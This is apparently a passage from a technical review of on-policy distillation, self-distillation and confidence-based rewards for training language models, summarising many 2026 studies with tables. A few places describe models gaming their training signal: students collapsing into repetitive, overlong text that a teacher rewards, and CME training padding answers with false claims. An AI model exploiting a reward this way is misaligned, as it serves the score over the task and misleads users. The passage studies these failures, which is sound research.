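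Distillation does not seem to teach abilities that the student wholly lacks. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled up to 1,024 answers per competition problem and checked doubtful cases by hand. They found that the student could already solve 73 of the problems at least occasionally. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 65 of these after distillation from one teacher and 63 after distillation from another. It solved no new problems in either case. Distillation did make the student more reliable, and with the better teacher its success rate on solvable problems rose by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

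### Cross-model entropy

Gorbett and Shirazi use a simpler reward, the second model's log-probability alone. They call its negative cross-model entropy (CME), so text with low CME is text that the second model finds unsurprising. The difference from distillation is clear when the reverse KL is written in another way:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_T(y\mid x)]+H(\pi_\theta).$$

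Distillation maximizes both terms on the right. The second term is the student's entropy, which comes from the student's own log-probability in $A_t$. CME drops this term, so nothing in its objective rewards variety in the student's outputs.

Suppose the second model gives three good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Distillation stops changing a student that matches these probabilities, because every advantage is zero. CME gives the answers rewards of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, so training continues until the student always writes the first answer. GRPO's normalization keeps the updates large throughout.

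The incentive can also favor repetition. An answer of 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a mean reward of −1. If the student appends 60 tokens of repeated text, each with a log-probability of −0.05 because a loop is easy to predict, the mean rises to −0.29. The experiments use a token-level version that compares the eight rollouts for a prompt position by position. Repetition would score well there too, since a repeated phrase is more predictable than new content at the same position. Comparing tokens by position is crude in any case. If the tenth token of one rollout completes a set phrase and the tenth token of another opens a new clause, the first will usually score higher, regardless of which answer is better.

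Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose ratings they discarded. An instruction-tuned Gemma model supplied the reward. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared answers to 805 test prompts. Each trained model beat its starting point, with win rates between 52.5% and 71.4%, where 50% means no change. The gains were smallest for models that already had instruction tuning. Gorbett and Shirazi describe one model as matching a version trained with DPO on human-style preference data. It lost to that version in direct comparisons, with a 44% win rate, although the two did about equally well against a third model.

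The controls, run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, are more informative:

| Model supplying the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Best Gemma model | 70.0% |

The random network's result shows that a little of the gain doesn't depend on information in the second model. The middle row matters more, because a copy of the starting model contains no new information. As a distillation teacher, the copy would give every token an advantage of zero at the start, but with CME it produced 13 of the 20 points. Most of the improvement on this model therefore looks like sharpening, which follows from the missing entropy term.

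Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse into bland or repetitive text with CME, but the training was short, and they report no measure of diversity or repetition. In one example they show, the second model gave the tokens of an empty, circular answer much lower probabilities than those of a thoughtful one. They rely on a KL penalty to limit drift toward the second model, but their listed settings give that penalty a weight of zero. In one published failure, CME training led a model to pad a correct answer with fluent but false claims. Asked for the capital of Australia, an instruction-tuned model answered "Canberra" and stopped. After CME training, it falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people.

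### Rewards from a tuned model and its base

Predictable text need not earn a reward if the score subtracts what an untuned model would have predicted anyway. Suppose somebody tuned a base model to maximize a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the base. The ideal result is $\pi_{\text{tuned}}\propto\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

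where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is the idea behind DPO. If both models give the next word of a loop a probability of 0.99, that word earns nothing, whereas CME would give it nearly the highest possible reward. A word whose probability tuning raised from 0.3 to 0.6 earns $0.69\beta$.

The formula recovers the reward used in tuning, so the signal still depends on any labels used in that tuning. The log-ratio reflects human preferences if the model was tuned on them, or a verifier's verdicts if it was tuned with a verifier. Thinking Machines Lab notes that any instruction-tuned model with open weights can serve as a reward model in this sense. The same dependence applies to the Gemma model behind the "label-free" CME results.

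On-policy distillation starts with exactly this reward when the student is the teacher's base model, because the student's probability is initially the base probability. The lab trained a base model on math with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student caught up with the teacher in under ten steps because reinforcement learning had already done the slow part, finding out which solutions work.

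Li and colleagues reversed the experiment by using the older model as the teacher. The student was JustRL-1.5B, a math model that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. When R1-Distill-1.5B was the teacher, JustRL lost all of its gains. It lost them again when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger sibling of R1-Distill-1.5B, even though the 7B model scores slightly higher than JustRL. Both teachers pulled the student toward their shared way of reasoning.

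### Why a stronger teacher can fail

From such comparisons, Li and colleagues conclude that distillation works if the teacher reasons in a similar way to the student and also knows something that the student's training did not already cover. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, tested seven pairs of models for 200 updates each. In this table, "RL" means that the teacher had extra reinforcement learning, and the loss is the reverse KL:

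| Student and task | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain, points | Share of gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model + RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | Qwen3-4B + RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, math | Same model + RL (JustRL) | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| | R1-Distill-7B + RL (Skywork) | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
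| | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |

A student could nearly copy a teacher that was a tuned version of itself. With larger teachers, the loss stopped falling while much of the disagreement between student and teacher remained. But the biggest accuracy gain came from a larger teacher that had extra reinforcement learning, so a plateau in the loss does not mean the student learned little.

The failing teachers' scores were still informative. Li and colleagues averaged the token advantages over each rollout and measured how well this average separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.73 for JustRL, which taught R1-Distill-1.5B successfully, and 0.75 for R1-Distill-7B, which did not. They suggest that the larger teacher's token scores pull the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancel, but they have not tested this. Zhang and colleagues found strong interference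 between tokens. When an update included only one token, that token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage. In ordinary training, with many tokens per update, it did so only about half the time. However, this held for several pairs of models, so interference alone cannot explain why some teachers fail.

Differences between the student and teacher also add noise. Huang and colleagues prove that when the two models are identical, distillation has no gradient noise, while SFT on the teacher's samples still has some. When the student often generates text to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, the log-ratio becomes huge, and distillation can be noisier than SFT by an arbitrarily large factor.

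One remedy is to run SFT on the teacher's answers first. This helped in Li and colleagues' experiments but not in Zhao and colleagues'. Zhao's students ended at 40.2% and 22.6% with SFT first, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it. Li's student was a base model, whereas Zhao's had already been post-trained, so SFT may mainly correct differences in format and habit that a post-trained student no longer has.

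A student model trained by distillation also learns its teacher's habits. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, used distillation with no task reward to pass on a teacher's shorter reasoning. A teacher chosen for its knowledge passes on its style in the same way, even if that isn't intended.

### Student text that the teacher would not write

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student's behavior has high probability under the teacher. But the teacher's probabilities can be a poor guide once the student's text has gone wrong. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetitive loop where the teacher, given the same text, assigns the next repetition as high a probability as the student does. The advantages are then near zero, so the student gets almost no training signal to stop repeating.

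Cui and colleagues documented a collapse with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. The student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers almost never had either fault. The problem was visible before training, when the top tenth of the student's answers, ranked by average advantage, contained the most overlong and repetitive ones.

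Cui and colleagues describe this as reward hacking of the teacher's preferences. Zhang and colleagues give a more mundane explanation for a similar collapse, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The base student and the teacher end their answers with different special tokens. Training suppresses the student's end token but doesn't teach the student to use the teacher's, so the student can no longer stop. Using the same end token for both models, or ignoring end tokens in the loss, prevented the collapse.

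The same mismatch may well explain the results of Cui and colleagues, whose models come from the same family. In one batch with the same student and a different teacher, Zhang and colleagues measured an advantage of −22.5 on an end token. Such a penalty would lower the average advantage of a 100-token answer that ends normally by 0.225, but would not affect an answer cut off at the length limit. Ranking by average advantage would then favor unfinished answers even if the teacher had no bias toward them. The two remedies that Cui and colleagues tried fit either explanation. Ignoring answers that hit the limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, and starting from an SFT model gave 16.4%.

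Long answers cause trouble even without such a mismatch. Li and colleagues cut long student answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the lead was only 2 points. In training, answer limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or more, runs became unstable late in training. In the run the researchers examined closely, the instability started at the ends of answers and spread toward the beginning.

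Zhang and colleagues switch to the forward KL at positions where the student gives little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. The forward KL directly raises the probability of those tokens, even if the student never samples them. Average math accuracy was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with ordinary distillation.

### Checking the teacher prompt by prompt

A teacher can also be wrong about a prompt, and its confidence is a weak indicator of when it is. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) sampled ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 prompts in math and in code. The teacher's confidence separated prompts it usually solved from the others with an AUC of 0.73 in math but 0.51 in code, which is close to chance. On code prompts it failed more than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong in 84% of cases.

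Their method has the teacher attempt each prompt three times and uses a verifier to check the attempts. If at least two pass, the student learns from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, the method drops those scores, and GRPO trains the student on the verifier's results for the student's own rollouts. The teacher's attempts mostly run when its hardware would otherwise be idle, and they lengthened a training step by 5.9% in the run where the team measured it.

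Gating raised the average over seven benchmarks from 54.6 to 56.7 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 62.4 to 63.5 for a 35-billion-parameter one. Part of the benefit comes from the GRPO fallback, which is ordinary RLVR. In math, the small student scored 62.2 without the gate, 63.5 when training skipped the rejected prompts, and 64.7 with the fallback. For the large student, skipping made almost no difference (71.6 against 71.7), and the fallback raised the score to 72.3. With a stricter gate that required all five attempts to pass, the small student did worse on one math benchmark than with no gate.

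This fix needs a verifier, so it is unavailable for tasks such as writing essays or giving advice, where the teacher's attempts cannot be checked automatically. For those tasks, the most relevant comparison in the study is with TrOPD, which uses no verifier and instead uses the agreement between the two models' token probabilities to determine how far to trust the teacher. It averaged 56.5 with the small student, 0.2 points behind gating, and 62.7 with the large one, 0.9 points behind. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the large student fell 2.2 points below its starting score with TrOPD but gained 4.0 points with gating. On some tasks, agreement between two models seems to be a reasonable substitute for a verifier, but it cannot expose a mistake to which both models assign high probability.

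## The same model, given extra information, as its own teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student model. It scores the student's rollouts, and its prompt includes information that the student's prompt lacks, such as a worked solution, an error message or a demonstration. Because both are the same model, they share a tokenizer, and the method needs no larger model.

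The score of token $y_t$ with context $c$ is the log-ratio

$$d_t=\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $q$ is the copy. This is the distillation advantage from the previous section, except that the teacher's advantage now comes from the context. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, call it a privileged-likelihood score and warn that it can be negative for a correct rollout. In an example adapted from theirs, the problem is to solve $2z+3=11$, and the teacher's hint is "Subtract 3, then divide by 2; z = 4". The student solves it correctly in other words. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

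| Student's text | Without the hint | With the hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| away: | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| 2z = 8. | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Halve: | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 |
| z = 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |

The correct rollout's total is −3.0. A negative total is normal, because the average score of tokens sampled from the student is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)$, which is never positive when the hint is fixed in advance. The problem is that an incorrect rollout can score much higher. One that writes "Subtract 3", gets $2z=9$ and ends with $z=4.5$ might score +1.15 for using the hint's words and −1.50 for its two wrong results, for a total of −0.35.

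### OPSD and SDPO

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version known as OPSD and tested it on competition mathematics. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model. Its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher generates no text and only scores the student's. The loss is the forward KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

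They trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems, with one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem. GRPO used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. These are average accuracies on three competitions:

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

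The "best" columns use whichever checkpoint scored highest on each test, and at the two larger sizes OPSD leads GRPO by only about a point. Its accuracy gain is therefore much less clear than its saving in generated text. On the AIME 2025 competition, training with forward KL took the smallest model from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, while reverse KL, the usual choice with a separate teacher, reached only 37.5%.

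*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) puts feedback on the student's own attempt in the teacher's prompt. If a program crashes, the prompt might include a division-by-zero error in line 73 and the input that caused it. If another rollout for the same problem passed the tests, the prompt includes that rollout too. This method, SDPO, raised Qwen3-8B's score on recent LiveCodeBench problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

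After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages as feedback, 42.6% with only successful rollouts and 48.3% with both. SDPO also beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token scores into one score per rollout, so part of the gain comes from the content of the feedback rather than from scoring each token separately. On science questions and tool use, where only successful rollouts were available as context, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better on biology with both models tested.

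SDPO updates the teacher's parameters slowly toward the student's. When the teacher always had the student's current parameters and differed only in its context, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Even a frozen teacher reached 48.8%. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

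OPSD needs a solution to every problem, and SDPO, in these experiments, needs a program that runs the tests. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations as the context, for skills that have no reward function. This is closer to writing essays or giving advice, where there may be a good example but no way to check a new attempt.

### When the ratio ranks tokens correctly

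There is a condition under which a ratio of this kind does measure how much a token helps. At some point in a rollout, let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of next token $v$ among continuations that will succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability among those that will fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}\mid v)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

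The logit rises with $p$, so a token gets a higher score the more it raises the chance of success. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time from this point, and a token comes next in 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The log-ratio is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The chance of success after the token is $0.15/(0.15+0.05)$, or 75%, and its logit is also 1.10. The simpler ratio $q_1(v)/\pi_\theta(v)$ ranks tokens in the same order. Here it is $0.3/0.2$, or 1.5, the factor by which the token raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%.

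Putting a hint in the prompt may not produce $q_1$, the model's distribution conditioned on success. If rollouts that say "halve" succeed as often as rollouts that say "divide by 2", conditioning on success doesn't change the balance between the two phrases, but conditioning on a hint that uses one of them makes that phrase more likely. Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection to contrasting a helpful hint with a misleading one, since the two may differ in length, layout or the values they reveal. Even with the true success and failure distributions, the scores are only guaranteed to rank tokens in the right order. Tokens worth 0, 1 and 2 could get scores of 0, 1 and 4, which would put too much weight on the last.

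A teacher given extra information can succeed every time and still not improve the student. The student sees only the prompt and its own text, so training with forward KL moves it toward the teacher's predictions averaged over all the contexts that could accompany that prompt and text. *PAST* (2026) proves that this average can match what the student already predicts. In its example, an output is a string of coin flips and succeeds only if all the flips agree. The teacher is given the student's last flip in advance and repeats it at every position, so its own outputs always succeed. The student does not have that flip when it writes the earlier ones. Averaged over both possible last flips, the teacher predicts heads half the time, as the student already does, so training changes nothing. With ten flips, the student still succeeds once in 512 attempts.

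Solutions to individual problems cause a milder form of this. *dOPSD* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which the student could learn only a weak consensus of teachers that had each read a different solution. Nguyen and colleagues report that results in the same analysis were better with rules that apply to every prompt. This is expected, because a rule such as a style guide is the same for every prompt, so averaging over contexts loses nothing.

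### Three checks, on mathematics and biology

Nguyen and colleagues propose checking three things before training on such a score: whether it tracks success, whether the feedback describes the rollout being scored, and how the loss uses the score. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on math problems and tested it on AIME 2025. For each rollout, another language model read the problem, the reference solution, the verifier's result and the student's reasoning. It then wrote one helpful piece of feedback, with some values hidden, and one plausible but wrong piece. Each token's score was the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two pieces of feedback.

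The first check used the average score over each rollout. This average separated correct from incorrect rollouts with an AUC of 0.505, about chance, and 0.474 after adjusting for length. Without the contrast, the average score per token was −0.033 in correct rollouts and −0.050 in incorrect ones. A judge model given the same inputs picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, so the context contained the relevant information, but the token probabilities did not reflect it.

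They then compared training on the verifier's reward alone with five ways of adding the token score to it:

| Training | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only (GRPO) | 64.2% |
| Plus token score, reduced where the policy is confident | 33.9% |
| Plus token score, with extreme ratios clipped first | 27.5% |
| Plus token score, with both changes | 30.0% |
| Plus token score and a full KL correction toward a reference policy | 24.2% |
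| Plus token score and only the part of that correction aligned with it | 25.0% |

Each version was trained only once and the test has few problems, but gaps of 30 to 40 points are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Unfinished answers don't explain them either, since the verifier-only model hit the length limit in 23% of its answers and the others in at most 4%. All five versions switched off the token score whenever a rollout's verifier-based advantage was zero, so its effect in those cases is untested. They include every group in which all rollouts failed, where a dense score would be most useful.

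Biology questions gave the opposite result. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, giving the teacher only the correct answer as context. With the model's long-reasoning "thinking" mode off, the AUC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With it on, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, also describe gains in mathematics as inconsistent, even where the approach succeeds in other domains.

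The two experiments are consistent with AUC predicting whether training will help, but they differ in model, subject, context and loss. A high AUC may also be a poor measure of the reasoning. A teacher given the answer can assign a high score to the token that states it and a low score to tokens that state a different one, which alone could separate right from wrong rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues hid values in the AIME feedback, which made this shortcut harder.

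The second check concerns circularity, where the feedback repeats the output being scored. In an extreme case, the output is 0 or 1, the feedback repeats it, and the score measures whether the two match. Every output then gets a perfect score, so the score cannot favor the right one. Similarly, feedback that quotes a rollout's own steps can raise the probability of those steps whether or not they are correct. In a separate analysis, the AUC was 0.588 when the feedback came from the rollout being scored. When the feedback was written for another rollout of the same problem, the AUC was 0.512 for one kind of feedback and 0.416 for another, though the 0.416 rose to 0.587 when comparisons were made only within each problem. Removing the circularity was sound practice, but it did not produce a reliable score.

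The third check is to trace how the loss changes the score. The average score at a position is never positive, so subtracting it raises every one-sided score and can turn a small penalty into a reward. Weighting also matters. In one run, the 10% of tokens where the policy was least certain received 57% to 71% of all token credit.

The choice of divergence affects how strongly training corrects the student when it is confidently wrong. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student assigns the wrong one a probability of 99.9% while the teacher assigns it 20%. The gradient on the student's raw output for that token is 0.80 with forward KL and 0.008 with reverse KL. This may partly explain why OPSD worked better with forward KL. However, when the teacher is wrong, the larger gradient pushes the student just as strongly toward the teacher's error.

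### Solutions to other problems

If OPSD works by passing on what a solution says, then giving the teacher the solution to a different problem should ruin it. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tried this, telling the teacher explicitly that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. These are results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three competitions:

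| Teacher's context | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 18.7% |
| Solution to the same problem (OPSD) | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other math problems | 26.1% |
| One fixed algebra solution throughout | 28.5% |
| The same solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
| The same solution, correct but wordy | 26.0% |
| Physics problems with solutions | 15.9% |
| Correct answer only | 15.3% |
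| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing extra | 0.8% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, giving the teacher solutions to other problems raised the student's average accuracy from 20.4% to 41.4%, while giving it the matching solutions raised accuracy only to 31.1%. So most of OPSD's gain in these runs did not depend on the teacher having the right solution. A worked solution in the prompt seems to change how the teacher writes, and the student learns to write the same way.

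The bottom row is strange because training with a teacher that sees exactly the student's input should change nothing. Something else about the teacher's prompt, perhaps its wording or layout, must have differed enough to badly damage the model. Such differences may also have affected the results in the other rows, each of which comes from a single training run.

Ichihara and colleagues ran the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with thinking mode off. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode off, while Zhao and colleagues measured 75% with it on. Training may therefore have recovered some of an ability the model already had, which would explain why a solution with a mistake worked as well as a correct one.

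The original OPSD setup has a related weakness because its student wrote with thinking mode off while its teacher scored with thinking mode on. When Ichihara and colleagues copied this setup with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose even when the teacher had no reference solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) runs teachers with and without a reference solution to separate its value from that of thinking mode. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that, in some settings, such a comparison attributes only part of the improvement to the reference solution.

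### Copied wording

The algebra example suggested that a teacher would favor the wording of its hint, and several studies have found this. Nguyen and colleagues summarize results from Harne and colleagues, who found that the teacher's predictions depended more on the reference's path than on correctness, and that much of the training signal fell on punctuation and common words. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) kept the problem and the student's text fixed but swapped one valid solution for another, and the teacher's predictions changed substantially.

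A few tokens can dominate training. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), 3% of tokens carried 52% of the total signal. After training, the paper's student models wrote phrases like "the given solution" when they had been given none. This happened even though the teachers solved many more problems with the extra context, so a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will teach.

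Zhao and colleagues limited how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss after finding that connecting words often outweighed mathematical ones. Without the limit, accuracy fell during training. Saadi and Wang give the teacher several partial views of a solution and average its predictions, which makes the result depend less on one wording. They report consistent gains over showing it the full solution. Nguyen and colleagues describe Purified OPSD, which subtracts what the teacher would predict if it saw the solution but not the question.

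Another remedy is to give the teacher less information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) replaced full solutions with more abstract hints, such as the name of a strategy. The best of these hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Giving only the final answer came within 0.2 points of giving the full solution, whereas in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment it left the model worse than before training. None of these remedies needs a verifier during training, but all need a reference solution, or at least an answer or strategy taken from one.

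### Lost hesitation and lost variety

A model with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to write "wait" or try a second method, so it gives such text a low probability. The student learns to produce less of this text too, but it has to solve new problems without the solution, where checking its work would help. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five thinking models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* and found that accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms when the models could reason at length. The loss grew with the amount of extra information the teacher received. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trace a similar decline to models no longer expressing uncertainty.

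Hübotter and colleagues present shorter reasoning as a benefit. SDPO's answers to science questions and tool-use tasks were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate overall. In their example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated one calculation four times and still got the question wrong. But hesitation can also be how a model discovers a mistake. Training with a teacher that already knows the answer discourages this useful hesitation along with the filler, so shorter reasoning could also reduce accuracy.

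Average accuracy can also rise while a model's outputs become less varied. Ichihara and colleagues found that OPSD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 37.4% to 40.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts fell from 70% to 65%. The larger models improved on both measures. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* attributes such losses to conditioning the teacher on the model's own sampled rollout, which feeds the model's biases back into training. Entropy may not reveal the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, notes that a self-distilled model can have higher entropy than one trained with reinforcement learning and still produce fewer distinct lines of reasoning.

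Since the damage grows with the amount of information, shorter or more abstract hints are the obvious fix here too. Hübotter and colleagues found that leaving the student's original attempt out of the teacher's prompt also helped. Without it, the student's average entropy was 0.38 instead of 0.23, and accuracy was 48.3% instead of 44.5%.

### Scoring does not find the mistake

A token score should at least change where the reasoning goes wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on wrong rollouts from logic puzzles and two levels of mathematics. One language model marked the mistaken sentences, and two others had to agree. For each rollout, the researchers compared the signal just after the first mistake with the signal after earlier correct sentences, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

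The teacher's predictions should shift more after the mistake than elsewhere, and the log-probability of what the student wrote there should fall. Averaged over the three sets of problems, the results were:

| Model and context | Shift in predictions | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reference solution | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, its own critique | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.2's critique | +0.84 | −0.69 |
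| Olmo-3-32B, reference solution | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Olmo-3-32B, its own critique | +0.47 | −0.27 |

With the reference solution as context, the small model hardly reacted to the mistake. Averaged over whole rollouts, the signal also did not reliably separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, even with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires a search that compares the rollout with the solution step by step, which a single scoring pass does not do.

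One fix is to have a model first write a critique that quotes each mistaken sentence and explains what is wrong. The teacher then scores the rollout with the critique in its context. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" became the teacher's most likely choice at 24% of positions after a mistake and 8% elsewhere. With the reference solution in context instead, the figure was 5% in both places. This would also explain why SDPO does well on code, since an error message with a line number already narrows down where the mistake is.

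How well a model can find mistakes in its own rollouts is less certain. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of rollouts. Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20% of its own, and some of those matches may be due to chance. The critic needs a reference solution but, in principle, no verifier. In this analysis, though, a verifier had already selected the incorrect rollouts, and the prompt prioritized finding every mistake over avoiding false alarms. A critic that also had to read correct rollouts might report mistakes that aren't there.

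### Repairs that bring back a verifier

Many other repairs keep the verifier and use the token score to refine its signal. In Yang, Qin and colleagues' *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the verifier determines whether a rollout's tokens should become more or less likely, and the privileged teacher determines only the size of the change. Maniparambil and colleagues describe a variant that compares a token's probability when the model is shown a correct rollout with its probability when the model is shown an incorrect one, which cancels effects common to both contexts. This requires a verifier to distinguish the two and at least one correct rollout in the group.

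Weighting tokens can still do harm when it keeps the verifier's sign. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two independent tokens in which plain credit changes both by 0.125. Positive weights of 1.8 and 0.2 keep the total credit and every sign, but the changes become 0.225 and 0.025. If the score gives the larger weight to the wrong token, that token gets 90% of the total change.

Simply mixing self-distillation with GRPO works in some cases. Hübotter and colleagues found that nine parts GRPO to one part SDPO gave much better results than SDPO alone for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and slightly worse results for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that OPSD and GRPO together beat GRPO alone when the context is well chosen.

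*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier to decide how much of each rollout to train on. When the teacher took over from the student later in a rollout, its accuracy held steady or improved if the rollout was correct, but fell sharply if it was incorrect. The method therefore distills all of a correct rollout but only the beginning of an incorrect one. Dropping incorrect rollouts altogether would waste much of the signal. In an SDPO experiment on code in *TISD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 48.0% when trained on all its rollouts and 37.2% when trained only on the correct ones.

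## The model's own confidence and agreement with itself

A copy of the policy with no extra information is useless as a distillation teacher, but its probabilities can still serve as a reward. With only a set of prompts, training can favor the rollouts the policy is more confident in or the answers it gives more often.

### Scoring confidence

Write $p_t$ for the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$ of its own rollout $y$, which has $T$ tokens. Four common confidence rewards are

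$$R_{\text{ent}}=-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t),\qquad R_{\text{avg-log}}=\frac1T\sum_t\log p_t(y_t),$$

$$R_{\text{seq}}=\prod_t p_t(y_t),\qquad R_{\text{cert}}=\frac1T\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t).$$

$R_{\text{ent}}$ is negative token entropy, and training on it is a form of entropy minimization. $R_{\text{avg-log}}$ is the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, which many papers call trajectory-level entropy. $R_{\text{seq}}$ is the probability of the whole rollout. $R_{\text{cert}}$ is self-certainty, which measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary. It is the reward in Intuitor, a 2025 method by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues.

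Self-certainty and entropy can rank the confidence of two distributions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, suppose one distribution gives 0.97 to a single token and 0.01 to each of the others, while a second splits nearly all the probability evenly between two tokens and gives the other two one in a million each. The first has lower entropy (0.17 against 0.69), but the second has higher self-certainty (5.9 against 2.1). Real vocabularies can have 150,000 tokens, so self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to irrelevant tokens.

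Three of these rewards are averages over tokens, which suggests they could give each token its own credit, but training usually gives the whole rollout the single average. Entropy and self-certainty depend on the distribution at a position, not on the token sampled from it, so as token-level credit they would give every candidate token the same score. Such a score has no effect on the average policy gradient, so a token could earn credit only by making later text more predictable. The log-probability of the sampled token does differ between candidates, but it always favors the likelier one.

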